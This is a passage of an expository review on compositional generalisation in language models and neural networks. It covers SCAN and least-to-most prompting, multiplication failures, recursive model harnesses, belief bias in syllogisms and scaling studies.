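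When GPT-4, rather than the parser, applied the grammars it had written, the share of languages with no mistakes fell from over 80% to almost zero. That measure is strict, because someone with an 80% chance of getting each of ten questions right has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Still, the gap shows that the model could state a rule it could not apply consistently. The parser was consistent because it treats every word of a given class in the same way. The researchers also helped by asking for a grammar, which indicated what kind of rule to look for.

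### Solving SCAN in pieces

The best-known language-model result on SCAN also depends on dividing up the work. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues wrote two prompts for OpenAI's GPT-3 models instead of training a model on SCAN. The first prompt has eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones. The second has 14 examples of how to turn commands into actions, with the steps written out.

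One of the eight examples is "look around right thrice and walk", which breaks down into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The model solves such pieces in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. "Look right" gives RTURN LOOK, "look around right" repeats that four times, and "thrice" repeats the result three times. The model solves the whole command last, when it can combine the answers it already has.

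The table shows accuracy on the length split. The standard prompt contains only commands and answers, while the chain-of-thought prompt has the same 14 worked examples as the new method but no decomposition.

| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

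The best model did about equally well on the other splits. It made only 13 mistakes on the length split. In six it misread "twice" or "thrice" when it followed "around", and in seven it treated "after" as "and".

Contamination is unlikely to explain much of this result. If code-davinci-002 had memorised SCAN's answers, it should have done better than 16.7% with the standard prompt. Contamination can't be ruled out, though, because the training data might have included the grammar in a paper or a program, and the model might have needed the decomposition to use it.

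The help in the prompt matters more. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN word, and the eight decompositions in effect show how to parse a command. One of the decomposed commands, "look around right thrice and walk", needs 25 actions, so it belongs to the length split's test set. The prompt doesn't list those actions, but the decomposition shows how to combine "around" and "thrice" with an action verb, which the original split withholds from training.

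The model also wrote its answers in a shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2 for LOOK LOOK, which a separate script expanded. This reduced an answer of 48 actions to a short expression, so the model didn't have to write the long outputs on which the recurrent networks had stopped too early. The script was a convenience, because Zhou and colleagues showed that the model could expand the shorthand itself with 99.7% accuracy after a few more examples. But without the decomposition, the score fell below the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni's best network had reached.

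### The parts without the whole

In 2023 many researchers took failures on long problems as a sign of a deeper limit in the models. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, all of which consist of simple steps whose results feed into later steps. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to zero on large ones. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

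They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. They also spent $50,000 continuing the training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, but this did not help.

Dziri and colleagues traced some of the partial successes to shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can tell that 347 × 586 ends in 2 without doing the whole multiplication. They concluded that the models matched pieces of a calculation to pieces seen in training instead of learning the general procedure. They also argued that errors add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

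Later work supports the observation more than the explanation. Writing out steps can help models a great deal with new combinations, as Pruthi and colleagues found with small transformers. On RELIC, o3 handled small problems but still lost accuracy as they grew. The largest change is that many systems no longer rely on a single pass through one model to solve the whole problem.

Zhang and colleagues studied this arrangement using a harness, which is the program around a language model that controls what the model reads and what happens to its output. Their harness, called a Recursive Language Model, keeps a long text outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends them to fresh copies of the model and combines their answers. For example, to count how many of several thousand questions ask about a place, it can have each copy label a few questions and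 let the code add up the labels.

Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model only on short versions of six tasks, with and without this harness, and then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, its scores on long tasks rose roughly in step with its scores on short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks, but those gains carried over poorly to the long ones. The harness also helped the model transfer a method between subjects. For instance, training it to find texts in a similar writing style improved its search for similar mathematics problems.

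Their explanation is that each copy of the model sees only a small, familiar problem, even when the whole task is new. A harness that allowed subtasks but gave the model less control through code did worse on some tasks, because the model had learned strategies such as reading a fixed part of the text. This works for short texts but fails for long ones, so training at one length cannot reveal the flaw.

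These systems answer part of the objection to least-to-most prompting, because the model learns to write its own decomposition. But they are not plain neural networks, because much of the combining is done by ordinary code, which applies an operation to any value of a variable. Fodor and Pylyshyn could have regarded them as Classical systems that contain a neural network.

### Believable conclusions

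Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison test also has a successor for language models. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether answers were more accurate when the logic agreed with what people believe about the world. They wrote new problems to avoid contamination and gave them to people and to five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

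Their simplest task closely follows the 2018 design. A participant reads "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and chooses between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The second is correct but absurd. Both people and models were accurate on these items, whether the right answer was believable, absurd or made of nonsense words. However, the models gave less clear-cut probabilities when the right answer was unbelievable, so content influenced the models even when it did not change their choice.

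The effect was much stronger in syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The models showed the same belief bias as people. Both were more accurate when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion, and both mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. With nonsense words, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to call every argument valid.

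The third task was Wason's selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Only D and 7 can reveal a violation, but people often choose D and 3. The problem is easier with a realistic rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Most of Lampinen and colleagues' human participants did no better than choosing two cards at random, which succeeds one time in six. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models generally outperformed people, and they too did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five models this difference between rules was only marginally significant.

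Models may make the same mistakes as people because they copied those mistakes from their training text, or because believable conclusions are usually true, so relying on them helps both people and models most of the time. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and they used models that wrote no extended reasoning. Evidence on newer reasoning models is less direct, but they do worse on Olympiad problems that have been disguised without changing the logic, which shows that familiar content still helps them.

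### Can scale replace a special design?

Language models are much larger than the networks of 2018 and learn from much more text. Redhardt, Akram and Schug tested whether size and data are enough by themselves for compositional generalisation in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025). They used multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. Each task combined a few modules from a fixed set, and the network had to carry out combinations it had not practised. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 560 when choosing three modules from 16 to 906,192 when choosing six from 32.

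The networks did better on new combinations when they were larger and when they were trained on more tasks. With 16 modules and three per task, their R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions, was between 0.95 and 1.00 on these combinations, whether the researchers described a task with a sentence, a list of numbers or worked examples. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

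Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate every combination of modules with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising the combinations one by one would take exponentially more units. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a compact solution. In networks that did generalise, a linear formula could recover the current task's modules from the internal states, which fits Soulos and colleagues' finding that a recurrent network trained on SCAN developed structured representations.

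Scaling up worked only if the training tasks covered the modules well. Networks did poorly if a module was missing or rare, or if one group of modules never occurred with the rest. In that last case, different systems of modules can produce identical training data, so the data don't determine the right answer. SCAN's jump split has a similar gap, since "jump" never occurs with the other words in training. The comparison is imperfect because the modules are unrelated to each other, while SCAN's verbs all behave alike, so "walk twice" is evidence about "jump twice".

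Poor coverage may also explain why Patel and colleagues' larger transformers tended to do worse on "jump". *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reached a compatible conclusion about images. In its controlled experiments, more diverse training data improved generalisation, but more data alone did not. The large pretrained vision models CLIP and DINO did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

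*-CFQ* found that, with network size and the number of training steps fixed, adding training questions kept lowering error rates on new combinations, but these combinations remained difficult at every training size. Nobody knows the full set of underlying parts and combinations in real text, so researchers cannot check whether a language model's training data meet the conditions that Redhardt and colleagues identified.

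### From language models back to the networks of 2018

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) separates the slow learning that adjusts a network's connections from the fast learning that a trained model does from its prompt. Slow learning may not generalise compositionally by itself, yet it can produce a model whose fast learning does. This distinction clarifies what the SCAN successes mean, because Lake and Baroni tested slow learning from SCAN commands alone, while Zhou and colleagues tested fast learning in a model already trained on a vast amount of text and code.

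The success of code-davinci-002 counts against a conclusion that some readers drew from the 2018 failures, that a network must have rules or variables in its design to handle commands like SCAN's at all. It does not show that the recurrent networks of 2018 had learned rules from SCAN, or that a better prompt would have let them, since they had no earlier training to draw on. It also does not contradict Lake and Baroni's claim that systematic learners need less data, because before the model was given its 22 examples, it had been trained on far more text than any person reads.

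Dasgupta and colleagues had doubted that adding training examples could correct bad heuristics across language as a whole. Chinchilla and PaLM 2 handled comparisons about puddles and seas, and about nonsense words, although no one had built a training set of comparisons for them. Ordinary text evidently contained enough variety for the models to learn this inference, but their errors on syllogisms show that their reasoning still depended on content.
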